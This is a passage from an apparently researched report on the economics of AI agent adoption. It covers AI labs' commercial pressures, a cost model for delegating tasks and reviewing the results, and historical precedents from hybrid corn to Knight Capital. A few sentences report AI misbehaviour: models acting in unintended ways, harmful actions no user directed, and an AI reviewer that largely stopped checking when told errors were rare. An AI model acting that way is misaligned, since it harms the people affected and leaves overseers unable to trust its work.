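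The Bank also called the financing "circular". For example, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and TSMC, which all make chips or rent out computers, together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its public offering. If sales of agents disappoint, such companies could lose money both as investors and as suppliers. The Bank was concerned about financial stability and did not claim that debt makes anyone release an agent too early. Still, lenders, suppliers and shareholders all now need people to adopt agents quickly, and a builder has to explain any product delay to them.

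### Usage data and lock-in

Releasing an agent can also help its builder make a better one. A coding agent's records show what it tried, whether the tests passed and which changes the programmer kept. These records resemble the work a builder wants to automate much more closely than ordinary internet text does. Business customers often forbid builders from training on their records, so a builder may learn more from individual subscribers than from the companies that pay it most.

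Competitors also seem to value a strong model's output. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to the article, these customers probably include other laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. That share of the first nine months' revenue would be $1.7 to $2.3 billion.

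A builder that releases early may also gain customers who find it hard to leave. PitchBook considers Claude Code's position strong because customers have connected it to the systems they use to test and release software. Forrester advises buyers to resist long contracts for the same reason. By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were paying about $900 for every $100 they had paid a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

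But customers may spend more because the product has become more useful, even if they could easily leave. Morningstar's analyst describes the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual, and the rapid growth of Codex suggests that programmers don't find it hard to try something else. Lock-in may become stronger in office work, where an agent needs access to a firm's records and the firm rearranges its procedures around the agent.

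### Microsoft and SpaceX

Some companies buy agents from laboratories they compete with. Microsoft gave some divisions and individual engineers access to Claude Code from late 2025, while its subsidiary GitHub was preparing a rival product, Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that shortly after the end of April 2026, Microsoft told most engineers in an internal announcement that their Claude Code licences would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI.

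Cost may have played a part, since the token bill for an organisation of that size can run into millions of dollars a year. Microsoft also benefits when its own engineers use and improve a product it sells. Either way, a rise in the use of Copilot CLI after April is weak evidence of which tool the engineers preferred, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their adoption study before the change. Microsoft still supplies computing to Anthropic and owns shares in it.

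SpaceX entered the market for coding agents by buying Cursor. It had merged with Elon Musk's AI laboratory, xAI, in February 2026, but xAI was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. In April, SpaceX secured the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for a partnership (Techzine, *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). It signed the purchase in June, days after listing on the stock market, and completed it on 14 August, paying entirely in shares (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026). The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue in early June.

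Cursor had reasons to sell despite its growth. It depended on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were selling competing agents, and it lacked the computing power to train a strong model of its own. Cursor's share of the market for AI coding tools fell from 41% in June 2025 to 26% in May 2026, according to Artvoice. SpaceX had a very large stock of chips and wanted Cursor's engineers and business customers, more than 3,000 of whom paid at least $100,000 a year. SpaceX also rents computers to Anthropic and Google, in deals worth about $26 billion a year combined, so it earns money from its rivals' agents as well as its own.

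### Reasons to hold back

Companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Business Today reports that this followed several incidents in which OpenAI's models had behaved in unintended ways. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue at the time, so the decision probably cost it money. But after those incidents, another one would have done more damage to the company's reputation.

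Anthropic has delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Its legal form gives it some room to do this because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The co-founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders can't force them to release a product. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business pressure, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's structure doesn't guarantee that the founders will give up profit for safety, though it allows them to.

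Business customers put more regular pressure on companies to make agents reliable. According to Huxiu's June article, unreliability was an obstacle for Codex, which still made mistakes on complex tasks, especially in heavily regulated industries. The risks Anthropic lists for investors include invented answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of models on which customers have built their procedures. Five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing one of them would hurt the company. Token pricing adds to this pressure because customers who pay by use can cut spending the day after a bad failure, without waiting for an annual subscription to end.

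However, customers mainly punish failures that they notice and that harm them. A firm may be happy with an agent that sends misleading emails to thousands of strangers. Builders have more reason to worry about such harm if they could be sued for it. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's share-offering document is that its models may take harmful actions "that no user or third party directed". How much such an action would cost Anthropic depends on liability law and on whether the victim can show which company's decision caused the harm.

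## When handing a task to an agent pays

Delegating a task to an agent costs more than the price of the agent, because someone also has to check the work, redo whatever is wrong and deal with the mistakes that nobody caught. The model below adds up these costs for a single task. Its dollar figures are made up, but it helps explain why firms would delegate some tasks long before others.

### A cost model for one task

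Suppose a firm can either have an employee do a task, or give it to an agent and have an employee review the result. Six quantities matter:

| Symbol | Meaning | Software fix | Large insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | Cost of a person doing the task | $400 | $200 |
| *a* | Cost of running the agent | $10 | $5 |
| *r* | Cost of reviewing the agent's work | $50 | $120 |
| *p* | Chance that the agent's work is right | 0.8 | 0.9 |
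| *d* | Share of bad work that review catches | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| *L* | Loss from bad work that gets through | $1,000 | $20,000 |

The firm pays *a* and *r* every time. With probability 1 − *p* the work is bad. If the reviewer catches the problem, a person redoes the task at cost *H*. If not, the firm loses *L*. The expected cost of delegating the task is therefore:

*C* = *a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

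The firm also pays once to set up the agent, which can include connecting it to company records and training staff to use it. Delegation is worthwhile when *H* exceeds *C* by more than the set-up cost per task.

For the software fix, running the agent and reviewing its work cost $60. One fix in five is bad, and a bad fix costs $460 on average, which adds $92 to the expected cost of each fix. The total is $152, so the firm saves $248 per fix. If the set-up costs $50,000, it pays for itself after about 202 fixes.

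The agent is right more often than a person on insurance claims, but the firm keeps the person because delegating a claim to the agent costs $739, compared with $200 for a person. Most of the $739 comes from the 3% of claims that the agent gets wrong and the reviewer misses. Averaged over all delegated claims, these errors cost $600 per claim.

Suppose now that people, whom we have so far assumed never make mistakes, also get 3% of claims wrong and that nobody notices. A person's decision then costs $800, which is the original $200 plus $600 for mistakes (3% of $20,000). The agent is now cheaper, because its cost rises only to $781. The only change for the agent is that redoing a claim costs $800 instead of $200.

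This second comparison is also biased, because it compares a reviewed agent with an unreviewed person. If a colleague reviewed the person's decisions too, at the same cost and with the same 70% success, the cost would fall to about $517 and the person would again be cheaper. An insurer in this position would gain more from reviewing its staff's decisions than from buying an agent.

The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the reviewer catches 69% of the agent's mistakes instead of 70%, the agent costs slightly more than $800, and the unreviewed person is cheaper. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that small differences can generally change the best choice abruptly in models like this one. For a given amount of checking, the benefit is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A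 tiny difference in how well someone spots errors can then move them from doing the work by hand to delegating it, or from checking the agent's work to not checking it, so two firms with nearly identical tasks could reasonably make opposite choices.

### Which tasks firms should delegate first

Delegation is most attractive when checking is easy. Software tests, for example, lower *r* and raise *d*. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use easy checking to explain why the first popular AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. But the models were also good at producing these things, so their popularity is weak evidence for that explanation. According to The Tribune's *AI cost savings may be offset by rising verification expenses*, Deutsche Bank expects AI to spread faster in mathematics, where a machine can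 check the result, than in medicine, engineering or law, where an expert has to.

Delegation is also more attractive when people can reverse errors, because this reduces *L*. If the person in the claims example never errs, the agent becomes cheaper once a missed mistake costs less than about $2,030. An insurer could keep the cost below that by giving the agent only small claims, or by making wrong decisions easy to correct on appeal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists reversibility and the difficulty of checking the result among the task traits that matter for delegation.

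High wages increase the saving, but by less than they increase *H*, because the reviewer usually earns a high wage too. In the software example, halving the cost of labour for both the fix and the review cuts the saving from $248 to $109, so the firm would need 459 fixes to recover its set-up cost. Similarly, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that automation in general brings only modest productivity gains where the workers it replaces were cheap.

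Finally, the firm needs enough similar tasks. A firm with only 100 fixes to make would pay $500 in set-up for each one, twice what it saves per fix, while a firm with 1,000 would pay $50. This gives large firms an advantage wherever an agent needs a lot of adapting. A freelance programmer who installs a ready-made coding agent has almost no set-up cost and may adopt just as early as a large firm.

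The price of running the agent matters less than these factors. The 40-step coding task described earlier used 4.3 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a list price of $10 per million input tokens. At that price, the task would cost about $43. Replacing the $10 in the example with $43 would reduce the saving from $248 to $215.

### What review costs in practice

OpenAI has measured most of these quantities for real office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations for tasks from their own jobs, then had other experts compare AI models' work with a human expert's. On a set of 220 tasks, a person took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 per task. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, making it 474 times cheaper.

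That advantage nearly disappears once someone has to review the work. Review took 109 minutes and cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. Their formula is the one above with perfect review, so *d* is 1 and *L* has no effect. GPT-5's work beat the human's 39% of the time, so the expected cost of delegating is about $307, and the expert alone would cost only 1.18 times as much. With perfect review, delegation pays only if *p* is greater than (*a* + *r*)/*H*, which is about 24% here. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so delegating to it would have cost more than having the expert do the task alone.

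Later models do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model matched or beat the human expert on 84.9% of the tasks. With this figure, the formula gives a cost of about $141 plus the price of running the model. The percentage is not directly comparable to the earlier one because it includes ties, but work as good as an expert's is presumably good enough to use. Review would now account for most of the cost. By Amdahl's law, even a flawless model would be only about four times cheaper than the expert unless review became cheaper.

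These estimates may be too low because the formula assumes that an expert redoes every losing piece of work from scratch, yet graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but worse than the human's. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that GPT-5 made the work at least 1.12 times faster if every rejected draft needed a full redo, and at most 3.56 times faster if none needed any repair. The estimates may also be too high. The tasks came with unusually complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them. The formula leaves out the time it takes to write such instructions, as well as catastrophic mistakes, which graders found in roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures.

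A small loss from each mistake can cancel out the time that AI saves. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task they had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using only if each extra wrong answer took a consultant less than about 47 minutes to correct. A client who acted on the wrong advice would probably lose far more than that time is worth.

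### How much to check

*r* and *d* are fixed in the model, but a reviewer who spends longer usually catches more. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute raises that chance by less than the one before. Suppose *κ* is five minutes, repairing an error takes ten minutes, and one that gets through wastes ten hours. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time.

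In both cases about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. Under these assumptions a better agent makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer responds by checking less. Accuracy improves only once the agent's error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. With other assumed search curves, the error rate of the finished work changes somewhat as the agent improves.

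A reviewer who trusts the agent too much will appear more productive than a careful one. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the values set in the experiment, it saved 21 minutes per brief but caused losses equivalent to 135 minutes. The test covered one AI reviewer and no people, but people misjudge these time savings too. Lijo cites a study by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools and misjudged the tools' effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

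A firm therefore has to measure *p* before choosing how much to check. In the five-minute example, it would need 352 drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that it could safely drop review. Only a firm that does the same kind of task hundreds of times can collect such a record, which is another advantage of repetition.

Firms can compromise by reviewing only some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a model in which unreviewed errors do more damage as they accumulate, because later actions build on them. In one example, where the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, the best policy is to review everything. The model is conceptual and includes no estimates from real firms, but it explains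 why partial review can make sense where the best choice in Huang and colleagues' model is all or nothing.

### Tasks and the steps around them

Economists usually study automation by dividing production into tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, a firm gives each task to either labour or capital, which includes machines and software. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes how the firm chooses between them by comparing how efficiently each does the task relative to its price. A robot that rents for $20 an hour and makes ten welds in that time costs $2 per weld. A welder who earns $30 an hour and makes twelve costs $2.50 per weld, so the firm uses the robot.

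The cost model in this section applies the same rule to a machine whose work may be wrong, so the price of that work must include review, repairs and losses. Better ways of checking can therefore lead a firm to automate a task even if the agent has not improved.

Both approaches consider tasks one at a time, although most work consists of steps in a particular order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that having an agent do several steps in a row can save labour, because a person needs to check only the final result. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Considered separately, the first two steps take less labour time if a person does them and only the last takes less with AI, for a total of 35.4 units. Giving all three to AI and repeating the chain until the result is right takes 15.6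 units. The firm should automate the middle step even though AI usually fails at it, because handing that step to a person would lose the time saved on the long first step.

Whether a firm uses AI at all can also depend on the order of the steps. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows with the same four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. The firm delegates both easy steps and checks once if they are next to each other, but does everything by hand if a hard step separates them. In records of how people use Claude, they find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This supports the theory, although for part of the analysis they had to use a language model to work out the order of the steps.

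Chains also make progress uneven. Small improvements to a model may change nothing until it is reliable enough for a longer chain, and then the firm delegates several steps at once. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that checking the final result takes the same effort however long the chain is. This is plausible for a program with good tests, but less plausible for a financial report, where a reviewer may have to trace a wrong figure back through every step.

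### The value of waiting

Even when delegation would save money today, a firm may do better to wait. Suppose the firm in the software example has 150 fixes a year and plans two years ahead. If it pays $50,000 to set up an agent now, it gains $24,400 over the two years. If next year's agent will be right 95% of the time and cost $20,000 to set up, the firm gains $27,550 by waiting for it, even though it saves nothing in the first year.

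But if the firm can put next year's model into the system it builds today, it would do best to start now. It would save $248 per fix in the first year and $317 in the second, for a total gain of $34,750. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, uses *ρ* for the fraction of future improvement that today's system can capture without another large set-up cost. A firm can raise *ρ* by keeping its data, instructions and tests separate from any one company's model.

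Faster progress makes AI more valuable but can also make firms commit to it later. If a firm learns nothing by deploying now, the expectation of faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance that deployment will be profitable later is greater than *ρ*, the share of future improvements that a system deployed now would capture. For example, if that chance is 80% and the system would capture half of future improvements, news of faster progress is a reason to wait. Uncertainty also favours waiting, because a firm that waits can still decide not to buy if progress is disappointing.

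Tewari also considers a pilot, in which the firm tries an agent on a small scale to learn how to use it. A pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. In the example, a $2,000 pilot would be worthwhile if it cut next year's set-up cost from $20,000 to $15,000. An organisation that keeps experimenting with agents without deploying them may therefore be choosing sensibly, provided it learns something it can use later.

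Some evidence suggests that firms do wait. Tewari cites research by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after the launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait, but their finding concerns investment in general, not spending on agents. Tewari's model also leaves out competition, and a firm that expects its rivals to use agents to cut prices or work faster has less to gain from waiting.

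### Losses and gains outside the model

The cost model uses averages, which can hide large risks. Ten employees who handle claims will make different mistakes, while an agent that misreads one rule may make the same mistake on every claim that rule covers. The expected losses could be equal, but a small insurer might not survive the agent's repeated mistake, so it would want a much larger saving before delegating. The model also counts only the firm's own losses, so a firm will find delegation more attractive if other people bear part of the damage.

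The comparison with *H* also assumes that a person would otherwise have done the work, but often nobody would. Suppose a minor software fault costs a firm $150 in lost sales. Paying a programmer $400 to fix it isn't worthwhile, so the fault stays. An agent with the same costs and reliability as before would fix it four times in five, for an average benefit of $120. Running the agent and reviewing the fix cost $60, and the bad fixes that get past review cost another $20 on average. If the firm abandons the bad fixes it catches, it gains an average of $40 from work it would not have paid a person to do.

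Comparing the agent with a programmer would put this gain at $248, which is far too high. It would also wrongly suggest that the programmer had lost work. Demirer and colleagues leave such cases out too, because they hold the set of steps fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo include new tasks, but concentrate on those in which people have an advantage over machines. Firms with long backlogs may therefore adopt agents early without replacing anyone, and records of what agents do will not show how much of that work people would otherwise have done.

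## What earlier automation shows about who goes first

The cost model predicts that firms will delegate first where delegating each task saves a lot and setting up the agent costs little. Agents are too new to test this over decades, but economists have tracked the adoption of earlier technologies for that long, often by county or firm. Their studies mostly confirm that adoption came first where the gains were largest. They also show why some firms with much to gain still took half a century to adopt.

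### Hybrid corn and the seller's choice of market

Hybrid corn, a cross between different strains that yields more than ordinary corn, went on sale in the United States on a large scale in the early 1930s. Some regions switched many years before others. To compare them, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same S-shaped curve to the data for each state and district. If *P* is the share of corn land under hybrids and *t* is the year, the curve is:

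ln[*P*/(*K* − *P*)] = *a* + *bt*

Here *K* is the ceiling at which the share levels off, *b* is the speed of the change and *a* fixes its starting date. A region goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years if *b* is 1, and in eight years if *b* is 0.5.

All three numbers depended on profit. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted hybrids on a tenth of their corn land by 1936, but farmers in parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) warns against blaming southern farmers for the delay, because few good hybrids for the South existed before the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality, and seed companies started where they could sell the most seed. Commercial sales therefore began in the Corn Belt, even though the main breakthrough came in Connecticut.

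Once farmers could buy the seed, how fast they switched depended on how much they stood to gain. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so a farmer who harvested 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one who harvested 20 gained only 3 to 4. Farmers switched fastest where yields were high and farms grew a lot of corn, partly because a large difference is easier to notice. The share of land that ended up in hybrids also depended on the gain. By 1959 hybrids covered almost all corn land in the Corn Belt, but in the dry west of Kansas and Nebraska the share settled at 30 to 60%, because the seed didn't pay for itself on poor land.

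Griliches explains differences in adoption between regions better than differences between individual farmers. He accepted that education and social status might determine which farmer in a district went first, and he admitted that his data made it hard to tell poor farmers from poor corn land. His finding about seed companies is the most useful for understanding agents. An industry may use few agents because no product suits it yet, and builders will get to the large, easy markets first. Programmers had good agents early partly because many were willing to pay.

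### Tractors that did most of the work

Farmers replaced horses with tractors gradually, from about 1910 to 1960. Early tractors sat too low to drive through a field of growing corn without crushing it. According to *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017), these tractors could do 77% of the field operations for ordinary grains but only 38% for crops grown in rows.

On corn farms, a tractor that did 38% of the work replaced almost no horses. Farmers still needed four to six horses to cultivate corn, and five or six horses could do all the other work too. In 1922, only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

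That changed after International Harvester brought out the Farmall in 1925, with high clearance and adjustable wheels. The company's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and only the president's special fund kept it going. Gross finds that from 1925 to 1930, tractor use grew faster in counties with more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. Adoption could be similarly delayed for an agent that handles most of an office job. If the remaining cases still require a clerk to be there all day, the employer saves little until the agent can handle those too.

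Large farms also adopted tractors sooner, since they could spread the price over more acres. But Olmstead and Rhode found in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that farmers also enlarged their farms after getting tractors, though this effect was weaker than that of size on adoption. Comparing the farm sizes of adopters and non-adopters years later will therefore overstate how much size affected adoption, since tractors caused some of the difference.

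*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2013) reproduces the slow S-shaped spread of tractors without the lack of credit or information that historians have often blamed. In its model, farmers can rent any machine and always choose the cheapest method. Real farm wages barely moved from 1910 to 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s, so horses and the people who worked them stayed cheap for a long time. Tractors also kept improving, and an index of their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. The model explains the national pace well, but it assumes that a tractor is equally useful on every farm, so it can't explain why wheat came before corn without Gross's evidence.

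### Electric motors in factories built for steam

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. When manufacturers began to buy electric motors in the 1880s, most replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms.

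Printers and clothing makers adopted electric motors before the largest users of power did. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that printers had over a quarter of all motor capacity in manufacturing by 1889. Both industries valued cleanliness and steady speed, which motors improved immediately. Electricity was also cheaper than steam for a workshop that needed little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Large plants could still run big steam engines more cheaply.

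Electric motors did not supply half of the power for factory machinery until about 1919 (David, 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). Electricity was expensive until large power stations brought the price down. But *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked and weren't worth replacing.

The big gains came in the 1920s, when firms built new plants with a separate motor on each machine. They no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could use light, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the others. Manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

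Electricity was only one cause of the rise in factory productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to use workers more efficiently. Ford's assembly methods spread in the same years. David and Wright argue that these changes reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much electric motors would have raised productivity alone.

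### Telephone exchanges and a job connected to everything

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) took decades to replace its telephone operators with machines, even though it was the largest company in the United States, could borrow easily, and made its own equipment. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented a machine for connecting telephone calls in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones 30 years later and replaced its last local operators, on an island with about 2,000 inhabitants, in 1978.

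*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains the first 30 years mainly by how many other activities depended on the operator. She connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, but also timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Someone had to find another way to do each of these things. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and they had to learn to dial. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a dial that had only digits. AT&T eventually printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the name.

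Machines also had to become as fast and accurate as experienced operators, which took until the late 1910s. After that, the order in which cities got dialling depended on cost. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers make about half a million and 45,000 make over a billion. Connecting calls by hand therefore became far harder as a city grew. By 1940, AT&T and the smaller telephone companies had introduced dialling in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, but in only 7% of those ranked below 500.

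Small independent companies used Strowger's automatic telephone switch well before AT&T did, often to provide service in rural areas where they couldn't staff a switchboard at night. AT&T was also an early adopter, but it wanted to control costs in crowded cities.

AT&T's engineers had expected machines to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80%. In the small and medium-sized cities that Feigenbaum and Gross could measure, the number of operators fell by nearly half, less than expected because people still handled long-distance calls and enquiries. The remaining operators were older on average, probably because the calls left to them were harder.

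AT&T is only one company, and a regulated monopoly, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that competition would have made it automate sooner. Regulators let it raise prices to cover new equipment, and splitting the market would have left each firm with fewer calls to spread the cost over. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years to get from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

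### Robots, large firms and scarce workers

Large firms' lead in adopting automation is clearest with industrial robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) tracks about 5,500 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. In 1990, around a third of firms with more than 200 employees used robots, compared with under 5% of smaller firms. By 2014, the shares had risen to about 60% and almost 20%.

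Firms that bought robots were already more productive and had higher output before they did so. Comparing firms with and without robots would therefore exaggerate the effect of robots. After allowing for this, Koch and colleagues estimate that robots raised a firm's output by 20 to 25% within four years and its employment by about 10%. Firms without robots lost jobs as their competitors automated.

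Among firms of the same size, those with more skilled workers were less likely to buy robots, presumably because robots replaced manual labour. Agents do office work, so firms with more skilled workers could easily be more likely to adopt them. Robot adoption was less permanent than Hall's account of sunk costs suggests. Of the 644 firms that started using robots during the study, 177 later stopped, and smaller firms were somewhat more likely to stop.

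A shortage of workers can lead firms to adopt machines even if the machines haven't improved. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo compare countries by how fast their workforces are ageing. Middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, and employers in an ageing country have fewer of them to hire. Ageing accounts for roughly 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. In 2014, American industry had about 9 robots per thousand workers, while Germany had 17 and South Korea had 20.

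The evidence for individual cities and firms is less consistent. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* cites research by Zator that links automation in Germany to labour scarcity. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities with tight labour markets for young women, from whom AT&T recruited its operators, did not get dial telephones any earlier. AT&T did complain of a shortage of operators, but this came from its own growth, because each new subscriber added more work than the last. A firm may likewise turn to agents when its workload outgrows its staff, even if plenty of people are looking for work.

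### The productivity J-curve

Factories and telephone exchanges both needed complementary investment, which is the spending on data, software, training and reorganisation that a technology requires before it pays off. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this investment distorts the figures people use to judge a new technology.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $20 million of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop their normal work to redesign procedures around a new system and train their colleagues. Output falls to $18 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are valuable, but accountants rarely record such improvements as an asset. The next year the firm produces $23 million, and measured productivity is 15% above where it started. That overstates the firm's productivity, because part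 of the extra output comes from the previous year's unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its old level, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that official statistics would have shown American productivity 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 if they had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. A gap that large can mislead anyone who judges a technology by its first few years.

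But productivity also falls when a firm buys a useless system. Early figures look the same whether the firm is at the bottom of a J-curve or the system has simply failed, so a seller can always tell disappointed customers to wait. Hidden investment is a more convincing explanation when there is evidence of it, as with the new single-storey factories. A firm that gave its staff access to agents and changed nothing else has invested little of this kind, so it has little reason to expect a later surge.

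### Trading programs and the Knight Capital loss

Programs that buy and sell shares are the closest precedent for software that acts alone under pressure from competitors. Unlike corn, tractors and switchboards, they do something that resembles choosing an action, and they have done so for years without a person approving each order.

Speed matters in trading because two prices that should match sometimes briefly differ, and the first firm to notice takes the profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured such gaps between two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so firms kept spending on speed just to remain competitive. People take about 200 milliseconds to react,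 which was too slow for the typical gap even in 2005.

Trading firms also had little to reorganise. Exchanges already accepted electronic orders in a standard form, and every trade produced a profit or loss that the firm could see immediately.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in a 2013 order. Knight had written new code for the system that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

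The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the server began sending out orders. An earlier software change had left it unable to detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

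Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody treated them as warnings. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function there too. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program enforced it. The firm needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

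Knight's software followed fixed rules. An agent that chose its own steps would fail differently, but the weakness in supervision would be much the same. No one could have reviewed millions of orders one by one, so Knight needed an automatic check, such as a program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones and stopped trading at a set loss. A regulation in force since 2011 already required such controls. The Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, much less than the firm had already lost.

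### How agents differ from earlier machines

A firm needs very little new equipment to use an agent, because it can do so on the computers it already has. AT&T had to rewire its telephone exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings when it automated them. A shortage of computing capacity at the AI laboratories could still slow adoption.

Agents also improve much faster than tractors did. The quality index for tractors took most of 35 years to double, while a single new Claude model cut the cost of a task by about 40%. Fast improvement makes agents practical for more tasks each year, though it can also make waiting worthwhile.

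The third difference is that an agent can do part of the work of installing itself. A coding agent can write the program that connects it to a firm's old database, draft the new procedure and prepare the tests. The older cases have no real parallel; Strowger's switch, for example, could not redesign the telephone directory. If set-up costs fall this way, small firms lose one of their main disadvantages.

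Some of AT&T's obstacles would remain. The company needed customers to learn to dial and regulators to approve new prices, and an agent can't consent on a regulator's behalf or make employees trust a new procedure. As Amdahl's law implies, the whole process can't take less time than these steps do, however quickly the software part goes.

Firms can also adopt agents without changing how they work. A browser agent uses websites and forms designed for people, so a firm can start within an hour. The mill owner who replaced a steam engine with a motor, and left the rest of the mill as it was, did something similar. Adoption is easy because nothing else has to change, but for the same reason the firm may miss most of the possible gain, since it might save far more by removing the form altogether.

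### The debate over speed

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three processes: advances in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products. Even if methods advance very quickly, products can spread only as fast as people and institutions change their habits. They expect products to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In medicine, for example, developers of prediction tools have often stayed with simple statistical models that doctors can understand.

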